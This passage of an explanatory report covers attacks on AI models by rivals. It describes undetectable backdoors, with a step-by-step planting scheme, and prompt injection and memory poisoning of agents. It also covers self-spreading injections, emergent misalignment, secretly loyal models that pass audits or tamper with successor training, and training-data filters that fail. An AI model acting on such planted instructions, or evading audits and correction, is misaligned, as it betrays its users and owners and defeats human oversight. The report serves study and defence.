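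Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is still far too slow to be practical, and that the "honest" models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits too. The second objection seems decisive for an attack on a rival, because developers don't normally scramble their models. A victim who found a scrambled circuit would have good reason to be suspicious whether or not it contained a backdoor. In the same year, Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformer language models. No efficient inspector can trigger those backdoors, even with access to the weights, but Eggen and colleagues note that they are not fully undetectable to an inspector with that (white-box) access.

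Two teams tried to extend the guarantee to ordinary image classifiers in May 2026. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the last layers of a trained network. They add a weak signal along a secret sparse direction in each layer and cover it with random noise. An optimised change to the image triggers the signal, which passes through the altered layers to the class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time across three architectures and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over random guessing.

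Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing their backdoored model from a clean one is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. However, the clean model in the proof is the original network with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues criticise this because ordinary training does not produce such a model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector must pass it as clean.

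That reply works if the inspector only wants to know whether a model misbehaves. A company worried about a rival also wants to know whether anyone has tampered with its model, and unexplained noise in the last layers would show that someone had. The proof doesn't rule out a test that finds the noise.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison but do not prove that their backdoor is undetectable. Their method strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, such as ships and trucks, and changes only the output layer. They conjecture that nobody can reliably distinguish the result from an ordinarily trained network, because trained weights contain many such directions and nobody can describe their distribution mathematically. The claim applies only to victims who have no clean model for comparison, and the researchers do not yet know how strong the planted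 signal can be before it becomes detectable.

In their experiments the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images from the chosen class. They call the loss of accuracy negligible, but in one case accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. The trigger also often worked on the clean model. It made the model label cars as trucks 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it, although for one pair of blood cell types the figures were 0% and 89%. So in some cases an attacker would have gained almost nothing by tampering with the weights.

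### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

The CLWE and Sparse PCA backdoors are undetectable only to inspectors with limited computing power. Someone who could try every possible direction would find the layers or the extra variance. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that removes this limit. For the models it covers, no test does much better than guessing, however long it runs.

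Their key makes a large change to the input that the model barely registers. An attacker could use this to slip something past a model that compares images, which would treat the altered picture as a match for the original. The network's first layer takes an input of n whole numbers and multiplies it by a random matrix A that has m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The attacker plants the backdoor in three steps:

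1. Choose a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, at random.
2. Draw each row of A from the usual normal distribution, but under the condition that the row multiplied by z comes out almost zero.
3. Train the rest of the network as usual.

Because Az is almost zero, A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the output hardly changes.

The tampering is hard to see because an honest random matrix already has lists like z. There are 2^n possible lists and only m conditions, so some lists bring Az down to around 2^(−n/m) by chance. Planting a list makes a matrix with twice as many such lists twice as likely to come up. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of lists varies very little between random matrices when n is much larger than m, so this changes the odds only slightly. Every honest model of this type therefore has the same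 weakness, but nobody knows a list that exploits it, and finding one from A alone is infeasible if lattice problems are hard.

They prove two bounds, given here without constants and logarithmic factors:

- inspector's advantage ≤ √(m/n)
- backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

Strength here is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest that the key holder gets. The distortion factor β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances, and equals 1 if they stretch all distances equally.

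Take n = 100,000, about the number of values in a colour image 180 pixels square, and m = 1,000. The advantage is at most √0.01 = 0.1. The strength is at least 2^100 / (10,000 × β), or about 10^26 divided by β. With m fixed at 1,000, other input sizes give the following:

| Input size n | n/m | Inspector's advantage, at most | Strength before dividing by β, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
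| 20,000 | 20 | 0.22 | 230 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10^296 |

As compression increases, strength grows very quickly, but the backdoor becomes harder to detect only slowly. An advantage of 0.1 is far from negligible, since an inspector given a model with a 50% chance of being backdoored could judge it correctly up to 55% of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a test that takes little computation and comes close to the limit. It squares every number in the first layer and adds up the squares. In the example, the total for an honest model averages 100 million and typically varies by about 14,000. Planting the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000. A difference that small is almost no help to a company with one model to check, but it adds up across models. A regulator with around 800 separately backdoored models from one supplier would see their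 combined total fall two standard deviations below the average for the same number of honest models.

The theorem covers only networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a compressing random matrix that training never changes, the later layers must roughly preserve the relative distances between their inputs, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The second condition rules out any later layer that compresses its input, which excludes most ordinary classifiers because they end with a handful of outputs. Language models don't fit either, since their first layer is a trained table of token vectors.

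The guarantee also weakens with depth. With a common setting for the units in each layer, every layer can multiply β by 100, so about 13 layers would use up the whole 10^26 in the example. The theorem would then guarantee no strength, though the real strength might be much higher.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little concealment. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave working out the actual advantage for later work.

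### Could a rival use such a backdoor?

All of these constructions require the attacker to control the training, or at least its random numbers, or to alter the weights afterwards. A company that supplies models to its rivals can do this, as can an insider or anyone who uploads a model that others build on, but someone who only plants text on public web pages cannot. The definitions also assume that the inspector has no original to compare with the suspect model, so a checksum of the original would still expose a swapped file.

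The attacker's gains are also limited. The white-box constructions for specific architectures flip a label, force a chosen label or make two inputs look alike, and all of them require the attacker to get a special input to the model. None of them gives the model a new goal. The signature construction comes closer, because a valid signature could in principle switch control of an agent to a second model with different aims, although anyone who read the weights could still find the signature checker. Applying this construction to agents is an extrapolation, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for classifiers and numerical predictors. A secret loyalty that needed no trigger could not be undetectable in their sense if it changed the model's behaviour on inputs that a tester might try.

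The proofs apply to AI inspectors as much as to human ones, because they assume a limit on how much computation the inspector can do, however intelligent it is. Where a proof assumes that a problem is hard, a more capable inspector could get round the proof by finding a fast algorithm for that problem, and nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method, and that nobody expected them to. That is some reassurance about lattice problems, which underlie several of those methods, but an AI system might still find a fast algorithm for them later. It gives little reassurance about planted clique, because no encryption standard depends on that problem.

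A fast lattice algorithm would expose the 2022 CLWE backdoor. The 2026 construction would stay just as hard to detect, because that part of the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about computing power. But outsiders could then find lists like z themselves, so the key would lose most of its value. The Sparse PCA backdoors rest on a different conjecture and might remain undetectable. A state or AI system that found a fast lattice algorithm and kept it secret could find CLWE backdoors that its rivals still thought were undetectable.

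## Can an AI be manipulated through its inputs alone?

An attacker can manipulate an AI through its inputs alone. In a benchmark that includes models released as late as November 2026, planted text took over the most resistant agents in 2% to 10% of cases and the least resistant in more than 90%. The effect usually ends with the session, but it can last if the agent saves the text to memory, writes it into code or copies it to other agents.

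An adversarial input works on a model exactly as its owner trained it, unlike a backdoor trigger, which is also an input but works only on a model that someone has already altered.

### How unnoticeable changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model examines a picture of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and answers yes if the total is above zero. The weights average 0.01 in absolute size. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.05, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0005, but they all push it the same way:

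change in score = 0.05 × (sum of all |wᵢ|) = 0.05 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 5

A picture that scored −2 now scores 3 and gets the opposite answer, though nobody would notice the change to any one pixel. The attack works because the attacker knows which way to push each pixel. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and if all the weights were equally large, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much.

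A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, much as a training program does for each weight. The attacker can then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this can change a deep network's answer.

The linear model is a simplification, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether real networks behave linearly near a given picture and found that they don't. They were even less linear in the directions attackers use than in random ones. So the sum above shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why a particular network fails where it does.

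### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a freely available program for the board game Go, plays better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. The attacking program leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, apparently because KataGo does not detect the threat to it. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

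KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then trained their attacker further and won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added the new positions too, but another freshly trained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was searching much more deeply. The training had helped, since these rates were lower than against the undefended program, but the attackers still won from positions that a human player would find easy to handle. New attackers overcame all three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested.

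Skill tests can miss a weakness like this because ordinary opponents don't steer the game towards it. A weaker rival can exploit it, but it needs enough practice against the target, or a copy of it, to find the positions where the target fails. Applying this board-game result to conflict between AI systems is an extrapolation, but language-model agents show a similar pattern.

### Prompt injection

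In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will process while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to send the attacker a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards the messages. The same email could work on every agent that reads it.

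The attack is possible because the model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one stream of tokens. Cross (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model has nothing like an ordinary computer's privilege levels to separate instructions from content. It has to learn in training which parts to obey.

Success rates depend heavily on who is attacking and how many tries they get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and some strategies worked across several companies' models. Gray Swan, the security company that organised such contests, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that carried over well from one model to another. *FrontierBreach*,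 a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, places its attacks in longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

| Test | Model | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's known attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan's known attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | 9.2% within 15 tries | Anthropic |
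| AI attacker against coding agents | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% of tries | Anthropic |
| The same, with filters on incoming text | Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.80% of tries | Anthropic |
| Attacks in office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% of cases | PromptArmor |
| Attacks in office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% of cases | PromptArmor |
| Attacks in office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% of cases | PromptArmor |
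| Attacks in office tasks | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% of cases | PromptArmor |

The two results for Fable 5.1 without filters differ so much because the second attacker was an AI that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. It had 200 tries at each scenario and, even with the filters on, succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers rarely know the target's exact set-up, and they risk detection with every attempt. Anthropic also warns that testing against fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

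All the successful attacks in the unfiltered coding test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had diverted about 64% of the requests to it from Fable 5.1, and the attacker never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This result is encouraging, but Gray Swan trains its attackers against earlier Claude models, and the Go results suggest that an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 would do better.

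Defences have improved quickly in some settings. In March 2026 VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. In a similar test of Fable 5.1 that September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

### AI systems that attack other AI systems

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red earned rewards for hijacking other models, which earned rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

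GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated version, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is close to one AI subverting a rival AI, although OpenAI arranged the test and reported the weaknesses so that they could be fixed.

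OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those in the prompt itself, not in material the agent fetches). PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against the same model in 33.3% of cases. The tests differ too much to compare the rates directly, but they show that a model can resist the attacker it trained against and remain vulnerable to others. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

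### When the effect outlasts the session

An injected instruction normally stops affecting the model when the session ends, because the text is no longer in its context. Nassi, Cohen and Yair call one version of this temporary attack "short-term context poisoning" in their work on Google's Gemini assistants, which they attacked through emails and calendar invitations. Their attacks could still switch on appliances in the user's home or record the user on video, and ending the session doesn't undo those actions.

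An injection's influence lasts if the agent stores the injected content. Many agents keep notes in a file or database and reread them in later sessions. If an injection gets the agent to save a false note, the agent later reads it as part of its own records, without the email or web page that would have made it look suspicious. According to Cross, researchers have corrupted agents' long-term memory this way, and the false information persisted across sessions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within ten days in July 2026. The security company Tenable found a related weakness in Gemini products that let an attacker leave text in a log or a user's search history for the AI to process later.

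Memory poisoning would suit the attacker in the chip-buying example. A false note that a certain supplier always lowers its prices at the end of the month would make the agent wait in every later negotiation, and the attacker would not have to alter any training records. The owners could delete the note, which is much easier than retraining a model, but first they would have to suspect it.

The effect can also persist in code. If an injection makes a coding agent add a security flaw, the flaw stays in the program after the agent has finished. If the owner then trains its next model on records of the agent's work, the attacker's text could also affect that model's weights. An outsider could thus poison post-training data without breaking into the owner's systems. A single record would probably have little effect, because even simple backdoors needed hundreds of examples in the poisoning experiments.

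### Instructions that spread between agents

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed self-copying prompt injections, which it compared to a computer worm. It had found them that June while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which an agent repeated the planted text in an email reply, so the next agent to read the thread would receive it too. In other cases, an agent deleted a report and copied the attack into a file, or followed Slack messages away from its task and forwarded the injection. The vulnerable agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

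Copying the text is only half of what a worm needs, because the next agent must also obey it. As with an infectious disease, an outbreak grows if

c × p > 1

where c is the number of new agents that read a copy from each affected agent, and p is the chance that a reader obeys and copies it again. If p were 1%, each affected agent would have to reach more than 100 others. Published success rates probably understate p for a serious attacker, though, because they average over many attacks that fail. An attacker would release the one that worked best in rehearsal, and a company that runs thousands of copies of one model gives that attack thousands of similar targets.

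Some defences keep outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. James Peters-Gill and colleagues extended one such design, CaMeL, to groups of agents. They recorded no successful attacks on one benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards. Even a perfect barrier of this kind would not prevent a false price in a document from leading an agent to make a bad decision.

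### What the attacker needs to know

Input attacks need less access than poisoning. A poisoner has to act long before the model is in use and may never learn whether the poisoning worked. An attacker using inputs can wait until the rival's agent is running, put text where the agent will read it, watch the result and try again. But each attempt may leave the text in the victim's records, and it affects only the agents that read it, whereas poisoning a model affects every copy.

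An attacker can find an adversarial input without the model's weights, but having them makes the search much easier. In the linear example, an attacker with the weights can see at once which way to push each of the 10,000 pixels. An attacker who could see only the score would have to change one pixel at a time and measure the effect, which would take about 10,000 queries. With only a yes-or-no answer, the attacker would usually need more.

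The same difference applies to language models. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to a text would make the desired response more likely, while one who doesn't has to learn from the model's responses. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attack that improves its text using probability scores from the target. Another method uses no knowledge of the model's workings and keeps only the more promising attempts. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that this second method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

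Holding the weights also lets an attacker practise in private. Thousands of failed attempts against a rival's live system could give the attack away, but the rival can't see attempts on a copy running on the attacker's own computers. GPT-Red succeeded using a simulation of the vending agent, and a stolen copy of the model would make such a simulation more faithful. A company therefore has reason to worry about any theft or inspection that reveals its weights, even if nobody can alter the original.

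## Would an attacker rather weaken a rival or change its goals?

An attacker who only wants to hold a rival back will probably prefer to weaken it slightly, because that takes little precision and looks like bad luck. Changing the rival's goals could benefit the attacker far more, but so far researchers have done this in a controlled way only for narrow behaviours they chose in advance.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks along this line. Their "model sabotage", or capability degradation, makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or more expensive to run. Their "model subversion", or goal hijacking, makes the model serve the attacker, and it comes in three forms:

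- A systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, affects every answer on the subject.
- A basic backdoor produces a fixed kind of harmful behaviour when its trigger appears.
- A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. The model works out for itself, in each new situation, how to advance the attacker's interests.

Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, though they think current models cannot scheme on someone's behalf. They add that the same method of attack may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Poisoned data that gives today's models a simple bias might lead a more capable model to scheme.

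The categories overlap in practice. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a backdoor that makes a military drone fail to engage any target bearing a certain mark. They count this as subversion, although the backdoor reduces the drone's competence. An attacker can therefore weaken a rival in just the situations that matter, without lowering its ordinary test scores.

| Aim | Precision needed | Visibility in ordinary tests | Value to the attacker | If it goes wrong |
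|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of capability | Low, apart from the size of the loss | High if the loss is large | A slower rival | The owner notices, or the weakened system causes an accident |
| Systematic bias | Moderate | High | A tilt in many small decisions | Exposure |
| Triggered backdoor | High, but for one behaviour | Low | A chosen act at a chosen moment | The trigger never appears, or a tester finds it |
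| Secret loyalty | Very high | Probably low in a capable model | Continuing service | A capable system with aims that nobody chose |

If one country slows a rival's AI research, every other competitor gains on that rival too, whereas a model made secretly loyal to the attacking country benefits that country alone. But a secret loyalty also leaves evidence of whom it benefits, which a model that is merely a bit worse than expected does not. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this evidence gives defenders a place to start, because they can look for special treatment of particular people or states.

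### Can a small loss pass for a disappointing model?

Banerjee and Aarne think degradation is relatively easy to detect, because owners monitor performance and run capability benchmarks. That is surely right for large losses. There are reasons to doubt it for small ones, although those reasons rest on arithmetic and not on experiments with real developers.

A small loss in capability is hard to detect partly because test scores vary by chance. A model that would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on a test of 500 questions, so a two-point loss could easily be noise. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the owner still doesn't know what the score would have been without the attack. The owner can forecast that score from smaller trial runs, but if those runs used the same poisoned data, the forecast may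 already include some of the damage.

Benchmarks also cover only some of what a model does. A coding agent could keep its scores on standard programming tests while becoming slightly worse at designing experiments, which would matter more to a company that uses it for AI research.

Small losses can be worth a great deal to the attacker if they slow growth. Suppose a rival's research output doubles every 6 months, and an attack stretches that to 7.5 months. After t months, output has grown by a factor of 2^(t/6) without the attack and 2^(t/7.5) with it. After two years:

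- without the attack: 2^(24/6) = 2^4 = 16
- with the attack: 2^(24/7.5) = 2^3.2 ≈ 9.2

The rival has lost 43% of the output it would have had without the attack, but the shortfall was only 2.3% after one month and 13% after six. Its owners would have seen output grow quickly throughout, and they had no unattacked version of the company to compare it with. They might notice a competitor pulling ahead, but they could attribute that to better staff or more chips.

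A single act of poisoning would probably not lengthen the rival's doubling time. If an attack cuts output by 20% once and growth then continues at the old rate, the rival stays about two months behind where it would have been. To slow the growth itself, the attacker has to damage each new model, or the damage has to carry over from one model to the next. It could carry over if models do much of the research, since a weaker model would take longer to build its successor.

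Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states will invest heavily in degradation at current levels of capability. They expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons. They also think it quite plausible that attackers will slow a rival by planting bugs in its training software rather than poisoning its data.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

The best-known evidence that an attacker can shift a model's values is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

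The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

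Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the intent the examples seem to imply. An attacker can therefore shift a model's values with data that never mentions values, such as flawed code, which a filter for hostile opinions would miss.

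The effect is less dependable than those figures suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked its eight main questions because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen beforehand, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different random seeds. Only two models showed the effect both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the effect may not be rare among the largest models.

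The two teams disagree about whether a developer can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter model and concluded that early stopping would not work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. If they are right, a careful developer could escape this kind of damage, and an outside attacker cannot control when the victim stops training.

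### Aiming the change

Betley and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". An attacker could use it to embarrass a rival, but a model that recommends crimes to bored users doesn't serve the attacker's goals or anyone else's.

The direction of emergent misalignment is also hard to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open models on 13 sets of narrow data and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. The paper also cites earlier work in which insecure code tended to produce control-seeking models,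 while incorrect advice produced models that gave harmful recommendations. The choice of data therefore gives an attacker some influence over how the model misbehaves, but much less control than they would need to choose whom it serves.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical agent of North Korea's leader who trains a model to nudge conversations about sanctions and nuclear policy towards Pyongyang's view, and otherwise to behave normally. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian regimes in general, or to be malicious, and its behaviour might then reveal the tampering. A more capable system with the wrong goal could endanger the attacker as well as the victim, though this extrapolates from models that mostly produced alarming statements rather than harmful actions.

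The essay nevertheless argues that there is little evidence that such misfires will deter attackers. One of the two studies it relies on, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and otherwise act as normal assistants. The training worked as intended, and the models passed audits that examined only their behaviour.

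These results support a weaker conclusion than the essay's. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Lamerton and Roger's models had loyalties that activated in a narrow range of situations, and their task was set. The agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself both when and how to act. That kind of loyalty would be worth the most to an attacker, but it is also the most likely to generalise in unintended ways.

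### Could a loyal model pass its loyalty on?

Forethought's worry that a loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors depends on a chain of events, some of which researchers have partly demonstrated:

1. An attacker gives a model a lasting, general loyalty. Experiments have produced only narrow loyalties.
2. The loyalty survives the rest of the model's training. The planted command in Hu and colleagues' agents survived post-training, but a command is much simpler than a goal.
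3. The developer hands almost all of its AI research to the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that frontier models increasingly automate the development of their successors, so companies have gone part of the way.
4. The model tampers with its successor's training. When Zhou and Sehwag (2026), in *RSI Control*, instructed current models to do this, they planted a hidden property in a small successor in 36% of runs, succeeding more often with changes to capability (45%) than with goals (20%).
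5. The successor acquires the same loyalty and passes it on in turn. There seems to be no published experiment that follows a loyalty through several generations.
6. The resulting systems become powerful enough to seize control for the attacker. This is speculation.

Forethought also describes a version with a password. An insider introduces the password after the model is in use, copies of the model that encounter it pass it to other copies, and together they tamper with the next model.

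The second step is difficult because later training could remove the loyalty. A loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run would have to survive three more months of legitimate training. The LessWrong essay concludes that the attacker must also train the model to resist correction, for example to pretend it has changed. Planting the loyalty at the end of training wouldn't solve the problem, because companies keep updating their models after release. The essay predicts that attackers will wait until AI can automate AI research, and then have a company's own AI researchers do the work.

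Errors in copying would also compound. If each generation had a 90% chance of acquiring the loyalty intact, the chance that five in a row would do so would be 0.9^5, or 59%. At 50% per generation, it would be 3%. A loyal model with control of the research could improve those odds by testing its successor and retraining it if it hadn't acquired the loyalty, but this would leave more evidence in the company's records.

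### Backups only help if the victim knows when the attack began

A defender can undo a swap of weights by restoring a clean copy. Poisoning is harder to undo because every copy saved after training on the poisoned data may carry the effect, and retraining on the same data can bring it back.

Suppose a company unknowingly trains on poisoned text in March and discovers the problem in December. If it keeps backups for only six months, it has no clean copy. If it has kept them all and knows when the poisoning began, it can return to the February version, remove the text and repeat the later training. If it knows only that something is wrong, it can't tell which backup to trust, and may have to retrain from scratch on data it can't be sure is clean. If the corrupted model wrote training material for its successor, the company also has to clean that material.

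Complete records would help establish the date. Banerjee and Aarne suggest logging every change to the training data, recording which model generated each artificial example, and perhaps saving the model's state at every training step. They acknowledge that the last measure would probably need too much storage. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone for 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Keeping just the data and the order in which the model saw it would take much less storage, but training usually can't be repeated exactly, so an auditor who reran it might get a slightly different model and be unable to rule out tampering.

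Forethought favours a tamper-proof record of all the training data. It thinks companies will more likely than not have one by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, Forethought thinks it more likely that they won't.

A victim might instead try to train the bad behaviour out. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmless examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar quick recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign the models, realign them and misalign them again.

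Such repairs can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common ones: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. After each repair, models could pass standard tests and still misbehave in contexts that resembled the original bad data. The owner could therefore be left with something like a backdoor that those tests had missed.

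Even a complete repair doesn't recover what the victim lost in the meantime. If the research company in the earlier example removed all the damage after two years, its output would again double every 6 months, but it would remain 4.8 months behind where it would have been without the attack. A hijacked model may have passed on secrets or made decisions that can't be reversed. The attacker may also try again. According to the LessWrong essay, a company can rerun its training with much more confidence once it has identified and removed the person responsible, but this works less well against states, whose hackers are hard to expel from a network completely.

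## Can a victim find or remove the tampering?

A victim can sometimes find tampering if it knows what behaviour to look for, but usually can't otherwise. In 2026 experiments, filters missed almost all of one subtle kind of poisoned data, and testers of secretly loyal models found nothing until they knew whom the models served. Two mathematical defences work without searching the model for its backdoor, but neither yet covers large language models.

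### Filtering the training data

Checking data before training can save the money that would be spent training a corrupt model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check against poisoned data that contains nothing suspicious. They made a teacher model favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write brief answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer in which software detected a reference to the target. One surviving answer explained an API, a connection between programs, as "a software intermediary".

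The researchers trained four student models on these answers and asked each to name its favourite country, religion or leader. Students trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The researchers also gave the defenders unrealistic help by telling a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and which target it favoured. In a separate test, they had a model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data written by Google's Gemma 3.

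| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Fully informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate as for clean ones. Yet the same types of filter caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor dataset. The researchers tried 11 defences in all, including a classifier trained on real examples of the poison for the same four targets, which stopped only the pro-Stalin attack. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewriting marginal. That seems too harsh, since rewriting cut the rate for Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%, though it didn't stop the attack.

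The attack requires a large share of the training data to be poisoned. In the main tests, every training example came from the biased teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors. Someone posting on public websites could hardly supply 40% of a developer's data, but a company might if a rival trains on its model's answers. The researchers tested only short answers, so they don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger in longer ones.

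Filters do better when the poison is explicit. Lamerton and Roger built their secretly loyal models from conversations that openly encouraged extreme acts to help a politician. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poison. At 3.125%, one of the three was.

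These counts are tiny, but they suggest why filtering the whole web is harder. In each sample, two clean conversations got the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In a collection of 100 million documents, that would be two million false alarms. A developer could delete every document with the top rating, since losing 2% of the data does little harm, but the top rating also missed at least half of the expected poison in each sample. If an attacker had planted 250 documents, more than 100 would probably remain.

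### Testing what the model does

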